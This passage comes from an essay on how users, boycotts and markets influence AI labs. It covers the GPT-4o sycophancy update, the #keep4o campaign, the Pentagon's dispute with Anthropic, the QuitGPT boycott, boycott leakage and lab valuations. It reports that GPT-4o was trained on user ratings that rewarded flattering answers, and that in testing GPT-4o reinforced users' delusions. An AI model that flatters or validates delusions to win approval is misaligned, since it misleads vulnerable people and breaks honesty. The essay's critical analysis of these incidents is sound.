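All three of Zou's attributes concern the user's own experience. So do most of the questions about money and risk in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 289 American adults about AI agents that carry out tasks for them. The survey asked what people would pay, what they expected to save and whether they worried about their privacy. To learn whether customers would pay to protect others, researchers would have to offer them two plans that work equally well for the user, only one of which comes from a company that lets independent experts test whether its model helps people build weapons. If users would pay an extra $2 for that plan, a lab would know there was some demand for safety that benefits strangers.

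What users want for themselves can make others safer or less safe. Many people in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues were happy for an agent to do most of a task but wanted a human to keep final authority. An agent that asks before it acts is probably safer for outsiders too. Keeping human reviewers out of conversations may have the opposite effect, because AI companies use them to investigate some suspected misuse. A company that gave its customers the privacy they valued at $11.20 a month might be less likely to notice a customer planning an attack.

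### Ratings and the flattering update

Users also influence AI products by rating their answers. ChatGPT shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside its answers, and OpenAI can use the clicks in training. Ratings have two advantages over purchases. They concern a particular answer, and a free user's click can count as much as a subscriber's. But a rating records the user's first impression, which can be a poor guide to whether the answer was true or good for them.

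In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o extremely flattering. The company described what went wrong in a post the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it noted can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

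An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Someone asks for an opinion of a bad business plan. An honest criticism gets a main score of 0.80 and a ratings score of 0.50, while a flattering reply gets 0.70 and 0.90. If the ratings count for a tenth as much as the main score, the criticism has the higher total, 0.85 to 0.79. If they count for half as much, the flattery does, 1.15 to 1.05. No user asked for a dishonest chatbot, and each rating may have been a sincere opinion of one pleasant answer.

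OpenAI's other checks on users' reactions did not catch the problem. The company said that users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users' response was good. People then posted examples of the model's absurd praise online, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days of its release.

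Users' complaints helped to fix a problem that their clicks had helped to cause. The complaints worked quickly because the flattery was easy to see and ridicule, and because users described what was wrong. A fall in subscriptions would have taken longer to appear, and might not have happened at all, given how well the update did in the trial.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Four months later, on August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the feedback and brought GPT-4o back as an option.

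Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined the protesters' reasons in 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, often as a friend or companion, and 13 percent said they depended on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users complained that GPT-5 was less creative, and others disliked its manner. At least one did not value the attribute OpenAI had improved, writing, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

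Lai argues that losing the choice of model helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. Posts that complained of lost choice were more likely to use the language of rights. This is limited evidence that one led to the other, because Lai measured both from the wording of the same posts, and someone angry about a forced change might well use both kinds of language anyway. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters cared about but not how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users agreed.

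*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a longer period, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. By then the discussion had spread from access to GPT-4o to changes in its behaviour and how OpenAI managed it. People argued about whether the newer models were adequate replacements and made specific demands about how a company should change or retire a model. Wu concludes that companies should consider users' experience when they make such decisions. But the study collected only posts with the campaign's hashtag, so it gives little idea of what users wanted if they preferred GPT-5 or didn't care.

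The campaign's success was partial and temporary. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, whichever model the user had picked. The protest kept GPT-4o available for six more months, until OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

Those months probably did not make ChatGPT safer. When Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per reply, including flattery, escalation and the reinforcement of delusions. OpenAI had listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, so the company was to some extent trying to reduce the closeness that many campaigners missed.

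The test has limits. It used 14 opening scenarios about subjects such as psychosis and conspiracy theories, with another AI model playing the user, and the two people who graded each conversation agreed only moderately. GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely challenged them, so the results don't show that it is a safe model. They also don't show that the campaigners were wrong to want GPT-4o back, since someone who used it to edit fiction may have lost a good tool and faced little of the danger.

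OpenAI changed its product in response to user complaints in both April and August, but only the April change clearly made it safer. The fault in April annoyed users, whereas in August many of them were defending qualities they enjoyed. The people most at risk from a chatbot that confirms delusions may be among the least likely to complain about it. When the harm falls on someone other than the user, such as the target of a fraud that a model helped to write, the user may have no reason to complain.

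## Boycotts and switching for moral or political reasons

Some customers leave a company because of harm to other people. When campaigners organise them into a boycott, they announce what the company must do to end it, so managers don't have to guess why sales fell.

### Lost sales and lost reputation

A boycott can hurt a company's profits directly if enough customers stop buying. It can also damage the company's reputation, because news coverage reaches people who never joined the boycott, including employees, investors and officials. The management scholar Brayden King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, calls these effects market disruption and mediated disruption.

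Reputation seems to matter more. In a 2008 article, King found that companies were most likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, especially if their reputations had recently declined. About a quarter of the boycotted companies conceded, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives a similar rate for King's later study, which covered 133 boycotts of 177 firms between 1990 and 2005. National newspapers had covered all of these boycotts, so boycotts in general probably succeed less often.

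Boycotts usually have little effect on sales. In the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King explains that people who denounce a company often keep buying from it out of habit, and that some boycotters, such as animal rights activists who boycott KFC, were never its customers. A political boycott can also prompt the company's supporters to buy more. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* describes a study of the food company Goya in which this extra buying exceeded the sales lost to the boycott.

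The evidence on share prices is mixed. King found that the average target's shares fell by half a percent when a boycott was announced and by another 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage. But Reason's *People Are Calling for Fans to Boycott the L.A. Clippers* cites a 1997 study in which targets' shares rose by 0.76 percent on average on the day the news came out. It is also hard to tell from a fall in share price which of King's two kinds of disruption investors expect, lost sales or lasting damage to the company's reputation.

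King's study suggests that the choice of target matters a good deal. Widely admired companies lost little at first, but boycotts of them received 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies outside *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired firms. King concluded that an admired company does better to concede early. Formal organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity supporters brought a boycott more coverage but did not make the target's shares fall further initially.

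A company can also respond to a boycott without giving campaigners what they asked for. In 1990, after two months of a boycott over the television programmes it sponsored, Burger King bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional values. McDonnell and King call such statements prosocial claims. Companies use them to protect their image by associating themselves with something good, without acknowledging the campaign. Judging whether a boycott worked therefore requires comparing what the company changed with what the campaigners demanded.

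### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The largest consumer boycott of an AI company so far grew out of a dispute over how the American military could use AI. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Department of Defense, but its terms prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from a later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

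In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic supported all lawful national security uses of AI except fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights.

On February 27, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that the company said the government had never before publicly applied to an American firm. Amodei (2026) confirmed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter arrived on March 4. Two days later, the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump also banned the company's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do any business with it. Anthropic maintained that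 the law allowed Hegseth to restrict only the use of Claude in military contract work.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two parallel designations in August and blocked the wider bans because the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions might cause military operations to fail. The dissenting judge replied that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law meant, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain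 risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant one.

The Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude, like any dissatisfied customer. It went much further by ordering its contractors to avoid Anthropic, because this used government power to take away other customers' business too. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The company is suing over the designation, so it has an interest in emphasising the damage, but replacing even $1 billion a year would take more than four million new subscribers at $20 a month.

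### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, within hours of the announcement about Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two are the uses Anthropic had refused to permit.

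The contract was more permissive than that list suggests. It let the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. It also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that the government can lawfully buy large amounts of personal data from brokers, and that using AI to analyse those data could amount to mass surveillance.

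OpenAI replied that it had protections beyond the contract's wording. Its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved. It argued that autonomous weapons would need models running on the weapons themselves, which the agreement did not provide for. It also said the contract referred to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at the time, so a later change in the law would not loosen the terms.

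By then, activists had already formed QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, they did so after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting Trump. In early February, QuitGPT promised to end the boycott if OpenAI's executives stopped all donations to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political fund. The Pentagon agreement gave the campaign a new grievance and a much larger audience.

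On March 2, three days after reaching the agreement, OpenAI announced amendments to it. The new language bars intentional use of the company's models for domestic surveillance of Americans and explicitly covers personal data that the government buys. OpenAI also said that the department had agreed not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, use the service without a new agreement.

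### How many people quit

The campaign's published figures count different things. TechRadar reported more than 17,000 pledges on the campaign's website before the Pentagon agreement. On March 2, Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reported the campaign's claim that over 1.5 million people had "taken action", which could mean cancelling a subscription or just sharing a message about the boycott. Within days the total was 2.5 million. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, this included people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott.

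Other writers made these totals sound more impressive when they repeated them. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported that 1.5 million of the 2.5 million had cancelled paid subscriptions, although Farrant had reported that this number had taken any of several actions. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* described all 2.5 million as signatures. By June the campaign claimed four million participants. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reports that the campaign based this figure on website signatures, social media shares and app usage data, which could easily count the same person more than once.

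Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), also from June, gives a much lower figure of 700,000, which it presents as a count of pledges to cancel a subscription. This figure predates the campaign's claim of 1.5 million, so it does not mean that the boycott had shrunk. A pledge is more likely to mean lost revenue than a shared post is, though some people who pledge never cancel and others may have had only a free account. OpenAI had not published its own cancellation figures.

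Independent data show a sharp reaction. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) reported estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. Americans' uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent from Friday to Saturday, February 28. Nearly four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, but the figure does not show what share of users left.

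Suppose an app has 50 million users and 20,000 of them delete it on an ordinary day. A 295 percent rise takes that to 79,000, or about 0.16 percent of users. Sensor Tower also found that uninstalls from February 28 to March 3 ran at three times the average of the previous 30 days. In the example, that would mean 240,000 uninstalls over four days instead of 80,000, a difference of about a third of one percent of users. Deleting an app does not cancel a subscription, and many of those who deleted it were probably not paying.

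Use of ChatGPT changed less than uninstalls did. Lee reports that daily American users of the ChatGPT app fell 2 percent from the week before, while visits to the website on Sunday were down 17 percent. Worldwide, daily users rose 3 percent on Monday. Claude gained a lot relative to its size, though ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store and, on March 2, had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the Claude app rose 28 percent on Friday and another 25 percent on Saturday.

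The boycott's possible effect on revenue is easy to estimate. If 700,000 people each cancelled a $20 monthly plan, OpenAI would lose

700,000 × $20 × 12 = $168 million a year.

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, so this is roughly 0.3 percent of that. The share would have been larger in March, when revenue was lower, but even at half the November rate it would have been only about 0.7 percent. If all four million people in the campaign's June total had cancelled subscriptions, the loss would have been $960 million, or 1.9 percent of the November figure. All these estimates are too high if some people would soon have cancelled anyway, as many ordinary subscribers do.

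The loss looks much bigger when compared with the business that caused the protest. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's one-year Pentagon contract from June 2025 was worth up to $200 million. OpenAI would lose that much revenue in a year if about 833,000 subscribers cancelled. A boycott that barely affects total sales could therefore still make one controversial contract unattractive. But OpenAI may have expected much more military business later, which would raise the number of customers who would have to cancel to change its mind.

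Both companies kept growing. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times its revenue a year earlier, though The Wall Street Journal found its annualized revenue roughly unchanged over October and November. The number of paying Claude users also rose sharply in the first half of the year, but a new model came out in the same period. The writer Benjamin Todd put the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July. The boycott clearly did not stop OpenAI's growth, but these totals do not measure how much faster the company might have grown without it.

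### Why OpenAI amended the contract

Customers were only one source of pressure on OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, describes a backlash inside the company. Many employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and the researcher Aidan McLaughlin wrote publicly that he did not think the Pentagon deal was worth it. Lawyers and civil liberties groups criticised the contract's wording, and journalists reported all of this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spent part of the weekend answering questions on X.

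The amendments came too soon for lost revenue to have mattered much, since subscribers pay by the month and three days of cancellations cost a company very little. But OpenAI could see cancellations as they happened and may have worried that more would follow. If that worry prompted the amendments, they were still a response to customers.

The content of the amendments is a better clue to what prompted them. They covered data bought from brokers, which closed the gap Jain had described. Nolan notes that Anthropic had reportedly asked the Pentagon for similar guarantees. OpenAI could not have learned from cancelled subscriptions which clause to rewrite. QuitGPT had originally demanded that OpenAI's executives stop their political donations, which the amendments did not address. The company responded to that complaint by saying that employees donate in a personal capacity.

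Altman's explanations also point to public criticism. He told employees that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to Axios' *Scoop*, he approached a senior Pentagon official to rework the contract, and said publicly that there was "so much focus" on surveillance that OpenAI wanted to make its position especially clear. An executive has little reason to admit that a boycott is working, so Altman's silence about cancellations is weak evidence that they didn't matter.

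The campaign won nothing in February, when it was asking only for an end to donations. The boycott was also far smaller then, so comparing the two months does not establish that employees and experts made the difference in March. The outcome fits King's finding that media attention is the best predictor of success, but not his share-price evidence, because neither company was publicly traded in March. Most likely, critics supplied the specific demand and departing users made it more urgent, though nobody has shown that OpenAI would have refused if every user had stayed.

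It is also unclear how binding the concession was at first. OpenAI's post described the new language as an addition to the agreement, but Axios's sources said the two sides had agreed on the wording without formally signing it. SiliconANGLE repeated this on March 3.

Under the announced text, the Pentagon could still use the models for all lawful purposes, and the clause on autonomous weapons stayed the same. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Nolan, called the surveillance language a significant improvement but noted that it did not address weapons. Even on surveillance, the text prohibits "intentional" and "deliberate" monitoring, which leaves room to argue over whether it covers information on Americans that the military collects while looking for something else. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled explanations raised further doubts about how far it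 would go to please the government.

The Pentagon also made demands as a customer. Documents described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) show that the military wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon could state its requirements directly to the people building the product, while protesters could object to the contract's published terms. The public learned of the request for minimal refusals only through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

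### Switching labs and buying less AI

QuitGPT's organisers directed people leaving ChatGPT in protest to other AI products, including Claude and Google's Gemini. Switching can reward a lab for its terms of use, such as a refusal to allow mass surveillance, and customers give up little because the products are similar. But it does not reduce the amount of money going into AI. If 700,000 people move a $20 monthly subscription from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI loses $168 million a year and Anthropic gains it. The industry might earn more overall, because Anthropic's paying customers were spending more on average than OpenAI's.

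Someone who wants AI development to slow down would have to buy less AI. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, called for a boycott of generative AI in September 2026 in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). He argued that the frontier labs were doing something irreversible and dangerous without public consent, and that neither they nor the government had a serious plan for the risks. He cited an Anthropic employee who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. On this view, switching from ChatGPT to Claude would not address the problem.

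A general boycott is harder for people than switching, since they must give up a useful tool rather than just change supplier. It is also subject to leakage, because the boycotters' lower demand reduces the price and other people then buy more. Suppose that at a price of P dollars a month, customers want 120 − 2P thousand AI subscriptions and companies are willing to supply 4P thousand. The market then settles at $20 and 80,000 subscriptions. If 12,000 subscribers quit for good, demand falls to 108 − 2P thousand, the price drops to $18, and the total falls to 72,000. Other people buy 4,000 new subscriptions at the lower price, which offsets a third of the boycott's effect.

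In general, the share of the boycott that survives is

s / (s + d),

where s is how many more subscriptions companies supply when the price rises by a dollar, and d is how many fewer other customers buy. Here it is 4/(4 + 2), or two thirds. If companies can supply any amount at the same price, the price does not fall and nothing leaks. If the supply is fixed, the price falls until others have taken up everything the boycotters gave up.

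AI companies rarely cut their prices because a few customers leave, but leakage can take other forms. A lab has a fixed number of chips in the short run, so when some users leave, it can offer the rest faster answers or higher usage limits for the same price, or sell the spare computing to businesses. Over several years, weaker demand could lead the lab to build fewer data centres, so more of the boycott's effect would remain. That effect also depends on whether investors, who care more about future sales than current ones, keep funding the labs.

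*Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) shows that leakage offsets the same proportion of one person's boycott as of a boycott by thousands. One person's effect on the price is tiny, but everyone else in the market responds to it. In the example, a single cancelled subscription lowers the price by one six-thousandth of a dollar. Other customers buy 2,000 more subscriptions for each dollar that the price falls, so together they buy an extra third of a subscription.

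This leakage weakens the motive to hold back even among people who care about others as much as they should. Suppose that each subscription does $9 of harm to outsiders, and that a conscientious user values it at $7 more than its price. If quitting prevented all the harm, the user would quit. But if a third of the effect leaks away, quitting prevents only $6 of harm, so the user stays. Everyone in the same position can reason this way, and together they buy more than is best for society. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a new kind of market failure, because it occurs even when consumers take full account of the harm they cause.

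Kaufmann and colleagues found that people mostly care about the consequences of what they buy. On average, people expect some leakage, where one person buying less leads others to buy more, but many do not anticipate it. In a market with one product, these naive consumers behave more responsibly than informed ones because they overestimate how much good buying less does. A campaigner who explained leakage accurately might therefore lose some supporters. With several related products, naive consumers may behave less responsibly than informed ones, because they also overlook how buying one product affects the market for another. A mixture of naive and informed consumers may produce a worse result than either group alone.

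## From sales to decisions about research and training

Purchases and boycotts steer AI development only if they change what labs research and train next. Customers in other industries sometimes have this effect, and economists have a theory of when to expect it.

### How demand attracts invention

The economist Daron Acemoglu set out the theory in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). An invention costs about the same to develop however many people use it, so a company seeking profit will work on whatever should earn the most in total.

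Suppose a software company can develop a tool for accountants or one for translators. It could sell to 2 million accountants at a profit of $10 each, or to 100,000 translators at a profit of $150 each. The accounting tool would earn $20 million and the translation tool $15 million, so the company would choose the accounting tool. Acemoglu calls this pull toward the larger number of buyers the market-size effect. If translations then became scarce and expensive, translators could afford to pay more for their tool. At a profit of $250 each, it would earn $25 million, and the company would switch. Acemoglu calls this the price effect.

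His model compares technologies for two groups of workers. The profit from inventing for group A, relative to group B, is

V(A) / V(B) = [p(A) / p(B)]^(1/β) × (A / B).

Here p is the price of what each group produces, A and B are the sizes of the groups, and β is the share of income that goes to workers. If β is two thirds, a 10 percent increase in the price of A's output makes inventing for A about 15 percent more profitable, while a 10 percent increase in the size of group A makes it 10 percent more profitable. The two effects often conflict, because a larger group produces more and so lowers the price of its output. Acemoglu showed that the size effect is stronger if the two groups can replace each other fairly easily in production, and that the price effect is stronger otherwise.

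In 2012 Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and two colleagues applied the theory to clean and dirty technologies. Research builds on earlier research, so a field that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. They found that temporary taxes and subsidies could redirect research permanently, as long as clean products were close enough substitutes for dirty ones. By the same logic, people who want a safer or narrower kind of AI could attract research to it if there are many of them or they pay well, and early support might have lasting effects.

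### Car buyers and clean patents

Strong evidence that buyers' values can redirect research comes from the car industry. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, start from a model in which two firms sell equally good cars to people who dislike causing pollution. A firm that invents a cleaner car can charge more and take the whole market. If it fails, the two firms share the market, and each earns less the harder they compete. The chance of a clean invention, which depends on how much the firm decides to spend on research, is

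z = (Δ / κ) × (1 − 1/γ^δ).

The level of competition, Δ, runs from one half (the firms collude fully) to one (they compete fully). The cost of research is κ, the new car is γ times cleaner than the old one, and δ measures how much buyers care about pollution.

If the invention is a car that is twice as clean and κ is one, raising buyers' concern (δ) from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of an invention from 15 to 25 percent when the firms collude, and from 29 to 50 percent when they compete. The increase is about twice as large under full competition because a firm with no other way to make money has more reason to please buyers.

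To test the model, Aghion and colleagues counted the patents of 7,060 firms in the car sector, comparing 1998–2002 with 2008–2012. They classed patents for electric or hydrogen cars and their batteries as clean, and patents for internal combustion engines as dirty. They measured attitudes using surveys in 25 countries, in which people said whether they would accept higher taxes, higher prices or a lower income to protect the environment. They assumed that a firm's most important markets were the countries where it had filed most of its earlier patents, so they gave German attitudes more weight for a firm with many German patents.

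They found that when a firm's exposure to green attitudes rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between firms, its clean patents grew about 16 percent more than its dirty ones. Where competition was one standard deviation stronger than average, the gap was 20 percent. These estimates account for fuel prices, environmental policy and the country where the firm is headquartered. The researchers also simulated a plausible rise in both green attitudes and competition, which increased the clean share of patents by 5.4 percentage points, as much as a 17 percent rise in fuel prices worldwide would.

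Buyers' values were able to influence research, but fuel prices and government policy had most of the influence in that decade. The clean share of patents rose by 34.6 points, even though people in most of the countries became less concerned about the environment. In the researchers' model, changes in attitudes and competition together account for a fall of 1.1 points. Adding the doubling of fuel prices turns that into a rise of 20.2 points, and environmental policy accounts for nearly all of the remaining increase.

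The study also measures attitudes people reported in surveys, not whether they paid more for cleaner cars. A carmaker might respond to green attitudes because it expects stricter laws to follow. When the researchers analysed each firm's patents in each country separately, attitudes had no clear effect on their own, though they still mattered more where competition was stronger.

Even so, car buyers have advantages that AI customers lack. An electric car is a recognisably separate product, and a carmaker has to recover the cost of developing it from the people who buy it. Frontier labs sell many products made from the same model, and they pay for research largely with money from investors who are thinking about sales many years away.

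### What a lab's valuation depends on

In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) works out how much a lab would have to sell to justify what investors paid for its shares. OpenAI raised money in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, when its revenue was about $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Anthropic raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion, with revenue running at more than $47 billion a year. The valuations were therefore about 35 and 20 times annual sales.

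Peterson treats each valuation, V, as the present value of all the cash the company will ever generate for its investors:

V = Σ Rₜmₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ + R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g) / [(r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰].

The sum runs over the first ten years. Rₜ is revenue in year t, and mₜ is the share of it left after running costs, taxes and investment. The discount rate, r, is the company's cost of capital. The last term is the value of the cash generated after year ten, which grows at a steady rate g. Peterson assumes that revenue grows by the same percentage every year until year ten, and solves for the year-ten revenue that makes the two sides equal.

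In the main case, the cost of capital is 15 percent, later growth is 2 percent, and the cash margin rises evenly from −10 percent to 25 percent. OpenAI needs revenue of $1.321 trillion in year ten, which requires growth of 49 percent a year for a decade. Anthropic needs $1.469 trillion, which requires 41 percent a year. If worldwide spending on AI software and services reached $5 trillion in 2036, the two companies would have to receive 56 percent of it. With a cost of capital of 10 percent and a final margin of 40 percent, OpenAI would need $347 billion and Anthropic $386 billion.

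Most of this value lies far in the future. In the main case, OpenAI keeps a quarter of its year-ten revenue, or $330 billion. A stream of cash that starts 2 percent above that and keeps growing at 2 percent is worth

$330 billion × 1.02 / (0.15 − 0.02) ≈ $2.59 trillion

in year ten. Dividing by 1.15¹⁰, which is about 4.05, gives $640 billion today. That is 75 percent of OpenAI's valuation, and the figure for Anthropic is 74 percent.

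Current sales, by contrast, hardly matter. Doubling both companies' starting revenue would reduce the revenue they need in year ten by only 2 to 3 percent. Early sales contribute little partly because the margin is negative in the first two years and close to zero in the third.

A boycott's effect looks even smaller by this measure than as a share of revenue. Suppose everyone in QuitGPT's June total had cancelled, OpenAI had lost the full $960 million in cash, and sales had recovered completely a year later. In Peterson's main case, the loss would have reduced the company's value by about $835 million, or 0.1 percent.

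Peterson does not claim to know what investors were thinking. Some also sell computing to the labs, so they may profit from those sales as well as from their shares. Others may expect income from advertising, drug royalties or stakes in other businesses. The calculation also holds the valuation fixed while changing the starting sales. If OpenAI's revenue doubled overnight, investors would surely expect more growth and pay more for the shares.

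### Sales as evidence of growth

Customers therefore have more influence when their choices change what investors expect. If investors cut their growth forecast for OpenAI by one percentage point a year and changed nothing else in the main case, the company's value would fall by about $54 billion, or 6 percent. That is more than 60 times the effect of the imagined boycott.

AI shares fell in October 2026 after news that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). They fell again in December after The Wall Street Journal reported that revenue was flat. The annual rate of $50 billion was nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal target (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). OpenAI is not publicly traded, so the shares that fell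 belonged to other companies. A few weeks of one lab's sales affected what investors thought the whole industry was worth.

The Journal's sources mainly blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. Consumers and businesses had both spent less than OpenAI expected after its launch, according to *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026). If the sources are right, customers made clear that they wanted a better model. OpenAI disputed the impression of weakness and said that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

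OpenAI can't ignore such news because it spends far more than it earns. A lab with such large losses needs investors to stay confident, and customers can shake that confidence. Constantin reports that OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after hoping in September for $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion. It's unclear how much of that reduction was due to slower sales. The Financial Times, which Peterson cites, described a company projection of $278 billion in further cash deficits from 2026 to 2030.

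Anthropic has promised to spend at least $518 billion on computing over about a decade, according to Reuters reporting cited by Peterson, and it must pay about 80 percent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contract, so they have some bargaining power because they could hurt the company badly by leaving. But its spending commitments also make it costly for Anthropic to slow down, even if its customers want it to.

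### The Brockman memo

On December 3, the day of the Journal's report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sent staff a memo about how to choose projects. Constantin, citing Bloomberg, reports that he replaced weekly users with "time-discounted revenue" as the company's most important measure. Brockman called weekly users a proxy because the company still has to turn them into revenue. He also told staff to plan for six months instead of two years, and noted that a public company would face more scrutiny of its business figures.

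Time-discounted revenue counts each dollar for less the later it arrives. At Peterson's rate of 15 percent, $1 billion due in one year counts as $870 million, and $1 billion due in five years as about $500 million. Neither report gives OpenAI's own rate or formula.

CNBC also saw the memo, and *오픈AI 브록먼, “늘어나는 감시” 대비 주문…주간 이용자 12억 명보다 미래 매출 택했다* (송, 2026) relays more of its contents. Brockman wanted staff to direct marketing and computing spending to regions with higher expected revenue, even if the same spending would attract more users elsewhere. He acknowledged that the company would build new features first for the people and businesses that can pay for them. The free and cheap versions of ChatGPT would stay, and he argued that revenue would fund the research needed to make the features cheaper for everyone.

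Changing the measure can greatly affect decisions, because use and revenue don't always move together. Peterson cites data from Vercel, a company that connects software developers to AI models, showing that the amount of text processed by OpenAI's models nearly doubled between June and July 2026, while its value at published prices rose by only about 15 percent. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing. The old measure counted all users equally, while the new one gives more weight to those who can pay or whom advertisers will pay to reach.

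The memo strengthens the link between sales and products much more than the link between sales and frontier research. Brockman said OpenAI would keep making long-term bets, such as drug development, and investing to stay at the frontier of reasoning models. He also told staff to accept the pressure to run a disciplined business but to refuse pressure that interfered with the company's mission. Customers will influence which features OpenAI builds in the next six months, but executives still decide whether to train a much more powerful model.

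### One model for many customers

In Acemoglu's theory, a company must choose between inventing for one group and inventing for another. A frontier lab often doesn't have to choose, because a single general model can write software, tutor children and answer customer complaints. The lab adds up what customers in all these markets might pay and compares the total with the cost of training.

A lab might expect its next model to cost $15 billion to train and to bring in $30 billion from programmers, $10 billion from students and $10 billion from everyone else. Suppose the students would prefer a patient tutor that couldn't act by itself on a computer. The lab would train the new model even if no students bought it, because it would still earn $40 billion. If they did subscribe, their money would help pay for abilities they didn't want. Under these conditions, nearly any purchase gives the lab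 some reason to make its general model more capable.

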